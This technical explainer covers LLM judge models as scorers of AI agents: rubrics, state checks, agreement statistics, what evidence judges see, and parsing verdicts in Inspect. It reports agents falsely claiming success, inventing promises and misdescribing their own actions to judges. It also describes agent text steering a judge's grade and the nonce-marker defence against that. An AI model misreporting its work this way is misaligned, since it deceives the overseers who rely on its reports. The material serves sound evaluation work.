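# LLM judges as scorers of AI agents: turning verdicts into numbers and choosing the judge model

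## What a judge-model scorer does in an agent evaluation

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, usually by calling tools. For example, it might query a database, read the result and then choose its next action. Evaluators test agents by giving them a set of tasks and scoring each run. Ordinary code can score some tasks because they have one right answer, or one right final state for a database. It can't score many others, such as replying to an unhappy customer, because many different wordings could work well. For these tasks, evaluators often ask a second language model, the judge model, to read and assess the work.

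The use of language models as judges spread after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. Their GPT-4 judge agreed with human votes on which of two answers was better more than 80% of the time. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes later judges of web agents as an extension of the idea of using a model as a judge.

### From a refund request to a score

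A task is a single test with fixed inputs and success criteria. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's run: messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent can tell the user that a flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation.

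The scorer is the code that turns a run into a score. Some scorers never call a model. A judge-model scorer does, and along with the work it sends the model a rubric, the written criteria for the assessment. (Anthropic's word for a scorer is "grader", which some other tools keep for the judge model itself.)

In an invented example, a shop's support agent answers customers in writing. A customer reports that a £40 kettle arrived nine days ago with a cracked base, and asks for a refund. The agent has four tools, which let it look up an order, read the refund policy, check whether an order qualifies, and issue a refund. The policy allows a full refund on damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, and up to five working days for the money to arrive. The agent uses all four tools in that order and replies: "I'm sorry about the kettle. I have refunded £40 to your card, and the money should arrive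 within five working days." The rubric requires the reply to give the right amount and waiting time, and to promise nothing the policy doesn't offer.

Scoring this run takes several steps:

1. The scorer puts the customer's request, the trajectory (or some part of it) and the rubric into a prompt, and sends the prompt to the judge model.
2. The judge model replies in text. It might write that the amount matches the order, that the waiting time matches the policy and that the agent promised nothing else, and then end with "GRADE: PASS".
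3. The scorer searches the reply for the label and so obtains the verdict, PASS. If it finds no usable label, the run stays unscored.
4. The scorer maps the verdict onto fixed endpoints, 1 for PASS and 0 for FAIL. The result is the run's normalised score.
5. The evaluation software averages the normalised scores $s_i$ over the $n$ tasks: $\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$. If 66 of 100 refund requests end in a PASS, the agent's score is 0.66.

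Published scorers work the same way. In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026), a study of memory in agents, the judge model receives the question, a reference answer and the agent's final answer, but not the rest of the trajectory. It returns a label, which the scorer converts to 1 for CORRECT or 0 for WRONG.

The verdict depends more on the rubric than this example suggests. If the agent had added that the customer could keep the kettle, and the policy didn't mention returning damaged goods, two careful people could disagree about whether the agent had promised something the policy doesn't offer. Anthropic's guide defines a good task as one where two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict, and it warns that vague rubrics lead to inconsistent judgments.

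### Exact matching, state checks and judge models

Exact matching is the cheapest alternative to a judge. The scorer compares the agent's answer with a stored target, either strictly or loosely. UK AISI's *Scorers* documents the options in Inspect, the evaluation framework of Britain's AI Security Institute: one scorer requires the whole output to equal the target, another looks for the target anywhere in the output, and a numeric setting removes currency signs and commas before comparing. Such matching works when a task has one right answer that agents can write in only a few ways. It's nearly useless for the refund reply. Requiring a match with a stored sample reply would fail almost every good answer, while searching for "£40" would also pass "I'm afraid we can't refund the £40".

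Strict matching can fail even on numerical answers. Anthropic's guide describes a benchmark, CORE-Bench, whose grading rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. One Claude model's score rose from 42% to 95% after fixes to the grading and several other faults, and a switch to a less restrictive software harness for the agent, so strict matching explains only part of the increase.

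A state check ignores wording and inspects what the agent left behind. For the kettle it would query the payment records and require one refund of £40 on that order and no other change. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a customer-service benchmark around this method. Their reward is a product,

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, such as a particular sum of money. A failure on either factor makes the reward 0.

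The method requires each task to have a single correct end state. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions for their simulated customers until only one database outcome was possible, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to check for remaining ambiguity. They acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent can make the right return without first asking the customer to confirm it. Such violations may be common. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found that the agent had violated procedure or interacted improperly with the user in 27 to 78% of the successes that τ-bench reported. Their method uses judge models for some criteria, so any errors those judges made also affect this range.

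Judge models can handle free text that neither kind of code check can, but they have no access to facts outside their prompt. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents an ordinary judge as a function $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the work under assessment, $C$ is the supplied context and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. If the deciding fact is in neither $x$ nor $C$, the judge has to guess. For example, a judge given only the agent's message "I have refunded £40 to your card" cannot tell whether the refund was made.

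Agents sometimes claim success when they have failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined failed runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found false claims of success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones. Judge models were poor at distinguishing these runs from real successes, even when given the whole conversation. Only 3% of failures in telecom tasks included such claims; there, the simulated user could check the state independently.

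Some direct comparisons favour code and others favour judge models. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people assess 120 runs by agents operating desktop software. Code that read the state of each application matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and a judge model working from the action record and screenshots matched it on 95. Text typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two looks about right in a screenshot, but the error is clear in the file. The study's setup favoured the code, though, because Wei and colleagues had already repaired their checks, partly by using a language model's assessments to find faults, and had dropped 17 tasks with criteria that code couldn't fully verify. Before the repairs, the code's agreement with people was 85%, still above the judge's 79%.

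Rule-based checks do worse on web tasks. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 runs from five benchmarks. The benchmarks' rule-based checks recognised only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful, while a judge built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, recognised 83%. The judge also gave more false passes: experts agreed with 70% of its passes, compared with 84% of the rules' passes. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested another GPT-4o judge on the same collection. Its estimates of agents' success rates differed from the human figures by 5.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 for the rules.

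The problem persists with newer agents. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed GPT-5.5 runs that the benchmark's automatic evaluator had marked as failures. The review found 9 to 14 additional successes per setting out of 165 tasks, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Strict answer formats were a common cause of the errors. Because the audit covered only runs marked as failures, it could raise the score but not lower it.

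These findings conflict less than they seem to. The desktop checks read the relevant state directly, on tasks chosen because code could check them. The web rules often had to recognise an answer or a page, and valid answers vary more than the rules' designers foresaw. A state check is therefore the better choice when code can inspect the outcome and someone can specify the correct outcome in advance. Exact matching is enough for short answers with one correct form. A judge model is useful when the quality of the text is part of the task, or when there are too many correct results to specify in advance.

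Many evaluations need more than one scoring method. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, uses code to score most of its goals and a judge model for the two subjective ones. Anthropic recommends deterministic checks where possible and judge models where necessary. In its guide's refund example, code confirms that the refund went through, and a judge model assesses the agent's empathy and clarity. In the kettle case, too, code should verify the payment, and the judge should assess what the agent told the customer.

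### One run at a time or two side by side

A judge model can assess one response by itself (pointwise judging) or compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one (pairwise judging). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a prompt template for each method, and its pointwise template uses a scale from 1 to 10.

Scorers for agents are mostly pointwise, meaning they judge one trajectory at a time. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares six judging methods for phone agents, all of which take a single trajectory and return success or failure. The judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) also presents one trajectory and asks for TRUE or FALSE. *BabelJudge* (2026), however, calls comparing two trajectories the standard approach. The examples here favour pointwise judging, but a count across benchmarks would be needed to settle which is more common.

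Pointwise judging suits agent evaluations because the evaluator usually wants to know how often an agent succeeds. A pairwise verdict doesn't show this, since the better of two refund replies may still promise money the shop won't pay. A win rate also depends on the opponent. Comparing every pair among ten agents takes 45 verdicts per task, while pointwise judging takes ten. Pairwise judging is more useful when both answers pass and someone has to choose between them, for instance when a team is deciding which of two versions of the support agent writes the better reply.

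### A judge and a human on the same 100 runs

To find out how far to trust a judge model, an evaluator can have a person label some of the same runs. Suppose that the shop does this for 100 refund runs, with these invented results:

| | Human: success | Human: failure | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Judge: pass** | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| **Judge: fail** | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

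The true-positive rate is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, here 54 of 60, or 0.90. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that it passes, here 12 of 40, or 0.30. This judge is fairly good at recognising proper refunds but rather lenient towards botched ones.

The agent's score is 0.66 under this judge and 0.60 under the human labels. The judge made 18 mistakes, but the scores differ by only six points because the 12 false passes and 6 false fails partly cancel. A judge can come close to the human success rate and still be wrong about many individual runs, so a figure like the 5.9-point gap above doesn't show how often the judge is wrong.

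Judge and human agree on 54 + 28 = 82 runs, so raw agreement is 0.82. That figure flatters the judge. A scorer that passed every run without reading it would agree with the human 60 times in 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if judge and human kept their overall rates of passing and failing but gave out their labels independently of each other. The judge passes 66% of runs and the human 60%, so they would both pass a run by chance with probability 0.66 × 0.60 = 0.396. They would both fail it with probability 0.34 × 0.40 = 0.136. The sum is $p_e$ = 0.532, and

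$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.532}{1 - 0.532} = \frac{0.288}{0.468} \approx 0.62.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The scorer that passes everything gets exactly 0.

Kappa also depends on the share of runs that succeed. Suppose the same judge, with rates of 0.90 and 0.30, scores an agent that succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100. Raw agreement rises to 0.88 and kappa drops to about 0.47, although the judge treats successes and failures exactly as before, so it helps to report the two rates alongside kappa.

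When the aim is to compare several agents, evaluators often use rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores order the agents, from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a reversed one. If a judge scored every agent six points higher than its score from human labels, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores would still be 1.

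## What the judge is shown of the agent's run

Before a judge model can assess the kettle refund, someone has to decide how much of the run to put in its prompt. The main options are:

- The customer's request and the agent's final reply. This is enough to assess the wording and to check whether the reply deals with the request.
- The full trajectory. The judge can now check that the agent read the policy, and that the refund tool reported a payment of £40.
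- Screenshots, for agents that work in a browser, on a desktop or on a phone. They show what was on the screen, which may not include the detail that matters.
- The state of the environment after the run, such as the shop's payment records. These usually don't show whether the agent checked eligibility first.
- Tools for the judge itself, so that it can query the payment records or open a file before giving a verdict.

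A scorer can combine these. More evidence often helps, but several studies found cases where it didn't.

### Two runs with the same prompt

Suppose one agent checks eligibility before refunding a kettle, and another refunds it without checking. Both send the customer the same reply. A judge that receives only the request and the reply gets the same prompt for both runs.

Let $V(\tau)$ be the part of trajectory $\tau$ that the scorer puts in the prompt. With its settings fixed, a judge model assigns a probability to each possible verdict, and these probabilities depend only on the prompt. So if $V(\tau_1) = V(\tau_2)$, then for every verdict $y$

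$$P(y \mid V(\tau_1)) = P(y \mid V(\tau_2)).$$

If two runs give a judge without tools the same prompt, it will fail both equally often over many repetitions, though individual verdicts may differ because many judges sample their replies at random. A stronger model or a better rubric doesn't help the judge tell the runs apart, because the change affects both in the same way. A judge with tools can find differences that weren't in the prompt.

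### Faults that never reach the judge

Evaluators can test a judge by inserting faults into correct runs and counting how many of the faulty runs it flags. The share it flags is its recall on faults, which is one minus the false-positive rate defined earlier. Mohammadi (2026) found in *trajectory-judge* that a judge can have respectable recall on faults that never appeared in its prompt.

The study simulates an online shop's support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and then reply. A script follows this procedure perfectly in six kinds of case, such as full-price refunds, refunds minus a restocking fee, and requests made after the refund window. A second program changes one step of a correct run and replays the edited tool calls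 in a fresh copy of the environment, so the recorded results match the calls. The refund tool pays out even if the agent has not checked eligibility, so an agent can skip the check and still refund the right amount.

This produced 400 trajectories: 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six faults. Every label is correct by construction, so the study needed no human annotators.

Each faulty run also has a clean parent, the correct run from which the program made it. Mohammadi uses the parents to define paired discrimination:

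$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(\tau_i) - f(\tau_i^{0})\right]$$

Here $\tau_i$ is a faulty run, $\tau_i^{0}$ is its clean parent, and $f$ is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it doesn't. A judge gets 1 if it flags every faulty run and no clean parent, and 0 if it flags everything, even though flagging everything gives perfect recall.

There were five judges. One was an ordinary program that applied eight fixed rules. The outcome judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small model that runs on a workstation, and it received only the request and the final reply. The step judge was the same model, but it received the full trajectory and an instruction to check each step against the procedure. The other two were variants of the step judge. One used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the other took a majority vote over three verdicts from the 14B model.

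The table gives results for the two single-verdict 14B judges. The Δ values come from the 251 faulty runs whose clean parents were among the 100 clean runs.

| Fault | Does the reply change? | Outcome judge: recall | Outcome judge: Δ | Step judge: recall | Step judge: Δ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fetches the order again instead of the policy | no | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | no | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
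| Refunds without checking eligibility | no | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | no | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |
| Clean runs flagged | | 33% | | 0% | |

The first four faults leave the reply unchanged from the clean run, so the outcome judge had no way to detect them. Its recall on them still ranges from 34% to 76%.

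These figures come from the outcome judge's false alarms. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 requests on orders the shop had already refunded. It flagged none of the other 50. Two of the faults, skipping the eligibility check and refunding the wrong amount, can only occur where a refund is due. The judge often flags correct replies in those cases too, which explains its recall of 74% and 76% on these faults. The first two faults occur in every kind of case, and the recall of 34% on them is close to the overall false-alarm rate of 33%. An evaluator who looked only at recall would conclude that this judge can detect three out of four wrong refunds.

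The prompt told the judge that not being able to see the steps was no evidence of failure, so careless prompting doesn't seem to explain the false alarms. They do depend on the software that runs the model. When Mohammadi repeated the test with the same model and an equivalent prompt but a newer version of that software, recall on the four invisible faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

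Separating faults that lead to the wrong refund or escalation from those that don't is not enough to show how well the outcome judge catches serious errors. The judge flagged 84% of the first group and 45% of the second, but more than half of its flags in the first group fell on runs whose replies were unchanged. Compared with the clean parents, the figures fall to 0.39 and 0.05.

### The same model, told to check each step

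With the full trajectory, the 14B model flagged all 200 runs with faults that were invisible in the reply, and none of the 100 clean runs. Part of this gain could have come from the new instruction, so Mohammadi varied the instruction and the evidence separately in a further experiment. Telling the model to check each step while showing it only the reply left paired discrimination at about zero. Showing it every step but asking only about the reply gave 0.69, and doing both gave 1.00. The model needed to see the steps to catch any of the four faults. The instruction mattered mostly for the mildest ones. Without it, the model caught all 100 refunds with a skipped check or a wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent fetched the order twice.

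The step judge did badly on invented promises. Of the study's four invented sentences, it caught the one about a €10 goodwill voucher all 8 times, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one case, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, which no tool result mentioned. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its written justification and accepted it.

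So a judge can have all the evidence it needs and still fail to compare the reply with it. A separate check of the reply might help, but Mohammadi didn't test one. In the kettle case, an evaluator could add a few invented promises to good replies and check whether the judge catches them.

The 8B model failed differently. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so its recall was 99% and its paired discrimination was about zero. Yet in 222 of its 297 correct flags, it identified the step the program had altered. The study can't show whether the model was too weak or the prompt didn't suit it.

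The eight-rule program raised no false alarms and caught every instance of four fault types. It missed all the repeated order lookups and all the invented promises because no rule covered either. A later rule requiring the exact order of steps caught the repeated lookups, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the original rules had passed.

### How far the support-desk results carry

Any judge whose prompt doesn't contain the fault must have a paired discrimination of zero on average. The other numbers come from one simulated support desk and two small local models, and stronger judges may well do better on invented promises. Zero false alarms in 100 clean runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, only about 55% of the step judge's flags would be correct.

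Injected faults also differ from the ones agents make. Mohammadi had the 14B model act as the agent in 60 runs, and the automatic checks failed 13 of them, always because the agent had stopped too early. These checks couldn't detect repeated lookups or invented promises. In this small sample, the outcome judge, which sees only the reply, caught more of the real faults than the step judge but raised many more false alarms. It flagged 11 of the 13 failed runs and 18 of the 47 that had passed the checks, while the step judge flagged 6 and 4. The share of faults that an outcome judge can't see will vary by agent and task, but it isn't negligible in general, given the procedural violations that Cao and colleagues found behind successes on τ-bench.

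*BabelJudge* proposes a related test with nine ways of damaging a good run. Four alter a tool call by changing an argument, removing a required one, adding a nonsensical one or swapping the tool's name. The others insert a call to an invented tool, drop an intermediate step, alter a tool's result, cut the run off halfway or pad it with repeated steps. The padding checks whether the judge favours longer runs. The judge compares the damaged run with the original, once in each order, and should prefer the original. The judge is shown either just the tool calls and their results, or those plus the agent's thoughts.

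This is easier than scoring one run, because the judge can spot the damage by comparing the two versions. A judge that passes this test might still accept the damaged run when shown it alone. *BabelJudge* also reports no results for the nine trajectory tests. It reports measurements only for text answers, with one 7B judge.

### Screenshots and page structure

For web agents, a judge can receive the final page as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements. Lù and colleagues compared the two in AgentRewardBench, their set of expert-labelled runs. Agents built on four models attempted 351 tasks, and six experts recorded whether each run succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck in a loop. A second expert labelled part of the collection and agreed with the first on success 89% of the time. None of the 12 judges tested exceeded 70% precision, the share of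 runs judged successful that really were.

They varied the input for one judge, built on GPT-4o mini:

| Evidence about the final page | Precision on success | Recall on success | Recall on loops |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% | 59.1% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 18.5% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 46.4% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 16.8% |

Either kind of evidence was better than none for judging success, but using both was no better than the best single choice on either measure. Adding page evidence made the judge miss more loops, though its loop reports were more often correct when it had a screenshot. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracts the judge. The differences in precision are small and come from one 2024 model, so they're weak evidence about current judges, but the drop in detected loops is less likely to be noise.

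Giving the judge more images can help when they cover more of the run. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* reports that accuracy rose by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points when judges were given 48 screenshots instead of only the last one.

A trajectory also contains the agent's account of what it did, which may be wrong and mislead the judge. In one of the web runs, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row, but its reasoning described this as the right one, and the judge accepted the description. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then said it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

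### The state the agent leaves behind

Evidence from the environment doesn't depend on the agent's account. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) tested how much this evidence adds when a judge decides whether an agent caused harm. They kept the judge model and the definition of harm fixed and varied the evidence. One judge got the trajectory, another got read-only tools for inspecting the environment, and a third got both.

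The trajectory judge and the state judge both gave verdicts on 127 harmful runs. Both caught 66 of these, the state judge alone caught 33, the trajectory judge alone caught 10, and neither caught 18. In the browser tasks, the state judge caught 95% of harms and the trajectory judge caught 23%. On a set of desktop tasks, the trajectory judge was slightly ahead, 67% to 64%.

A judge can miss a problem when it isn't shown the relevant evidence. An agent might send a file to the right mailing list without detecting that the list includes an outsider. The trajectory looks routine, and the problem is visible only in the membership records. Conversely, an agent that obeys a malicious instruction may leave the environment unchanged, so the evidence is only in the trajectory. A state judge can also have trouble with deletions, because the state it is shown may contain no sign that the file ever existed.

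A single judge given both kinds of evidence missed more harms than the state judge did. It also made fewer evidence-gathering calls on the desktop tasks, 7.4 per run compared with 18.5 for the state judge. Running the two judges separately and flagging a run whenever either one flagged it worked better, catching 86% of the harms. However, a false alarm from either judge is then enough to flag a run. On 86 harmless desktop runs, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms and the state judge raised 14, so the combination must raise at least 14.

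### Judges that use tools

You et al. define an agentic judge as one that carries out checks and uses their results to reach its verdict. It might open a file, run code or search the web, and then decide what to check next. Zhuge, Zhao et al. (2024) tested an early version in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, where three coding agents attempted 55 software tasks with 365 separate requirements. The judge could map a project's files, find the relevant ones and read them. It agreed with the consensus of three human experts on 84 to 92% of the requirements, depending on the agent and on whether the judge also had a record of the agent's actions. A plain judge model agreed on 60 to 84%. Even the 84% overstates how well the plain judge works, because it came from an agent that met so few requirements that marking almost all of them as unmet was usually correct.

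On one agent's work, agreement rose from 65% to 90% as the judge gained a map of the project, the ability to read files and a way to locate the right ones. Retrieving passages from the trajectory then brought no further improvement. Adding a memory of earlier verdicts lowered agreement, because one mistaken verdict could lead to others.

*AJ-Bench* is a larger and more recent test, with 155 tasks and 516 trajectories from web search, file and database work, and office software. For the last two groups, it rebuilds the final state of each run so the judge can inspect it. It measures judges by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With tools, GPT-5 mini improved from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. The tools didn't fully make up for using a weaker model, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without them, higher than GPT-5 mini with them.

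The gains were uneven in ways that F1 does not fully show. On the file tasks, DeepSeek with tools wrongly failed 9% of successful runs, down from 30% without them, but still passed 49% of failed runs, down from 50%. On spreadsheets, the tools did reduce false passes, from 33% to 19%. In a smaller test of other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it had tools.

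DeepSeek's errors were mostly in interpreting evidence, not in failing to look for it. In the file tasks, about 56% came from misreading what a tool returned and 37% from faulty reasoning about correct evidence. For example, one task required the agent to move every file with duplicate content into a folder, but the agent left one copy of each behind. The judge compared the files and considered the correct, strict reading of the task, but then accepted the agent's version as defensible. More reasoning didn't reliably fix such problems. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium reasoning effort and 73.8 at high.

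Tools also help only if they reach the deciding evidence. The judge that Wei and colleagues compared with code on desktop tasks could fetch extra screenshots, but it still did worse than the code. A configuration mistake can also keep a judge's tools from reaching the evidence. Promptfoo's *Agent Rubric* documents a scorer that hands the judging to a coding agent. By default, that agent works in an isolated temporary folder without the project's files, and the evaluator has to set a working directory to give it access. Without that setting, the agent has tools but no more information about the project than a judge that reads only the output.

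### What the extra evidence costs

In the support-desk study, the outcome judge took 3.5 seconds per run and the step judge 10.4. The step judge's prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 580 for the outcome judge, and it wrote three times as much. The majority vote tripled the time again without a measurable gain. For the coding tasks, Zhuge and colleagues spent almost the same on both kinds of judge, $30.58 with tools and $29.63 without, but the full evaluation took 118 minutes with tools and 11 without. The human experts needed 86.5 hours.

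Inspecting an environment can cost more. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Setia and colleagues paid about $0.51 per desktop run for the state judge and $0.27 for the judge with both kinds of evidence, which was cheaper because it checked less. With a DeepSeek model, the state judge cost about $0.04. They advise against running such a judge continuously. Instead, an evaluator can run it once over a broad set of tasks, see where it disagrees with the existing code checks, and write new checks for the harms the existing ones missed.

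## From the judge's reply to a verdict

The judge model replies in text, and the scorer has to find a verdict in that text. One example is Inspect's general-purpose judge scorer, the function model_graded_qa. UK AISI's *Model Grading* documents the function's current behaviour, and UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* gives a simplified version of its code.

### The kettle refund in Inspect

The scorer starts with a prompt template and fills in five fields:

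| Field | Source of the text | In the kettle example |
|---|---|---|
| question | The task's input | The customer's message about the cracked kettle |
| answer | The agent's final output | "I'm sorry about the kettle. I have refunded £40…" |
| criterion | The target stored with the task | The rubric: right amount, right waiting time, no promise beyond the policy |
| instructions | Inspect's default, or the evaluator's own | Explain your reasoning, then give a grade |
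| grader_nonce | A random code, new for each request | 3f9a1c7e |

By default, the question field holds only the original request, so the judge, like the outcome judge in Mohammadi's support-desk study, can't determine whether the agent checked eligibility. The include_history setting adds the full chat history. If the evaluator hasn't stored a target with the task, the criterion field stays blank and the judge gets no rubric from it.

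The default instructions tell the judge to reason first and then write a line reading "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. An R package that adapts Inspect's scorers keeps an older wording in *scorer model*: "First explain your reasoning, then end with GRADE: $LETTER." The order matters because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, and each word depends on the words before it. Reasoning written after the grade can therefore only justify it, not affect it, unless the model has already reasoned privately before replying.

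Longer reasoning isn't necessarily better. The R package's developers now ask judges to be brief because, according to the release notes, judges tended to "talk themselves out of" a reasonable score. The notes give no figures, so this is weak evidence.

Suppose the judge replies to the kettle prompt: "With the amount alone, this would be GRADE: I. But it also gives the correct waiting time and promises nothing else. GRADE: C". The scorer uses a pattern to find the last grade in the reply, which is C. If it had used the first grade, it would have failed a good refund. The pattern accepts variations such as bold type, square brackets around the letter, or an equals sign in place of the colon. It ignores words like "downgrade:".

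Inspect then checks that the letter was one of the judge's options. The default options are C and I, and an optional setting adds P for partial credit. If the last grade is a P that wasn't an option, the run stays unscored, even if the judge wrote "GRADE: C" earlier in its reply. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), versions before August 2026 used an earlier grade from the reasoning instead, and until September the scorer accepted the malformed "GRADE: CI" as correct. The same replies can therefore get different scores in different versions of Inspect, which is a good reason to publish the version number with the score.

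Evaluators who write their own instructions have to change the pattern too. If the shop asks its judge for "VERDICT: PASS" but keeps the default pattern, the scorer will find no grade in any reply and leave every run unscored. Custom instructions or patterns also switch off the check on permitted letters, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*.

When the scorer finds an acceptable grade, it stores the letter and the judge's full reply. A later step converts C to 1 and I to 0.

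### Why the agent's text can affect the grade

The judge receives the rubric, the instructions and the agent's answer as one text. A language model does not strictly separate text it should follow from text it should assess, so wording in the answer can affect the grade. This can happen by accident, for example when an agent asked to mark a student's essay ends its answer with a grade for the essay.

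Inspect has several safeguards against this. The scorer takes the last grade in the reply, so a grade the judge quotes from the agent's answer doesn't count as long as the judge ends with its own. The template also puts each field between markers that carry the random code. Inspect generates the code after the agent finishes its answer, so the agent can't include it in a fake marker. The judge is instructed to treat any similar marker without the code as part of the field, and to treat the task and the answer as material to grade, not as instructions.

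Older templates use fixed markers without a code. For these templates, Inspect rewrites any matching markers in the fields. UK AISI describes this rewriting as only a partial defence.

The random code makes the default prompts about 150 tokens longer. It also makes every prompt different, so Inspect can't reuse saved replies from earlier grading requests, and scoring the same log again may give slightly different grades.

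These measures help the judge identify where the agent's answer begins and ends, but they don't help it detect false statements inside the answer, such as the claims of success that misled the judges of web agents.

### Free text and structured output

Code that extracts verdicts from free text can fail without an error message. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports using a judge to mark a small model's answers to trivia questions. The first results were 190 CORRECT, 10 RETRACTED and no INCORRECT. The code had searched for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT", and since the longer word contains the shorter one, it counted every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. The researchers had already read transcripts with plainly wrong answers, so they knew that zero was impossible. They fixed the code to match whole words and to test for INCORRECT first.

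Counting how often each verdict occurs takes little effort, and every evaluator should do it. It's less useful for finding errors that affect only a few replies, because the counts may still look plausible.

Extracting numbers from free text can fail in other ways. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of judge bias, extracted scores from 1 to 10 that followed the word "Score:". Some judges wrote the score in words, gave a range or chose a number outside the scale, and some replies reached the length limit before the score. These failures affected fewer than 3% of each judge's replies.

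Structured output avoids many of these problems. The evaluator supplies a schema, which describes the fields a reply must contain and the values each field may take, and the model's software restricts the reply to that format. For the kettle, the schema could require an explanation followed by a verdict of PASS or FAIL.

Using a schema can greatly increase the share of readable verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two chatbot answers. When the judges replied in free text, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had no readable verdict, compared with almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The unreadable replies had reached the 4,096-token limit before giving a verdict. Ayyagari then switched to a schema that kept the explanation before the verdict, and at least 99.8% of verdicts in the main study were valid for every judge and benchmark.

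The 24% figure isn't typical of free text, though. Explanations for this kind of judgment usually take a few hundred tokens, and Ayyagari attributes the overlong replies to repetition loops caused by an unusually small allowance for reasoning. The schema may have made these loops less likely, but it isn't clear why it helped, since a model could still repeat itself inside the explanation field until it reached the limit.

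Unreadable verdicts can be very rare even at large scale. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, one judge made 486,620 grading calls. Its replies followed the requested format in 100.0% of calls on multiple-choice questions and 99.99% on open-ended ones.

*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) examined judges of code comments in several languages and found that the rate of unreadable replies depended heavily on the language and the prompt. Some judges also returned valid JSON, a common format for structured data, with nothing useful in it. A scorer should therefore check both that the JSON is valid and that the verdict field holds one of the permitted values.

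Restricting the format might also change how well a judge reasons. Ayyagari found that verdicts were about as unstable with a schema as without one, but this doesn't show that they were equally accurate. An evaluator who switches to structured output can check this by having the judge assess a sample of runs both ways and comparing the results with human labels.

Some tools have the judge submit its verdict through a tool call. Microsoft's *Grader* documents a scorer whose judge must call a tool named submit_grade exactly once, with a score and reasoning for each criterion. If the call is missing or invalid, the scorer reminds the judge up to twice. Inspect's built-in scorer doesn't ask again if it can't read the verdict.

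### Labels and directly stated numbers

A judge can choose a label from a fixed list or give a number. OpenAI's *Graders* offers both. In the label version, the evaluator lists the permitted labels and which of them count as a pass, and the judge model must support structured output. In the number version, the judge gives a score within a range, 0 to 1 by default.

Labels make faulty verdicts easier to detect. If the only options are PASS and FAIL, any other word is an error. With a range from 0 to 1, a score of 0.8 doesn't show whether the judge applied the rubric carefully or guessed.

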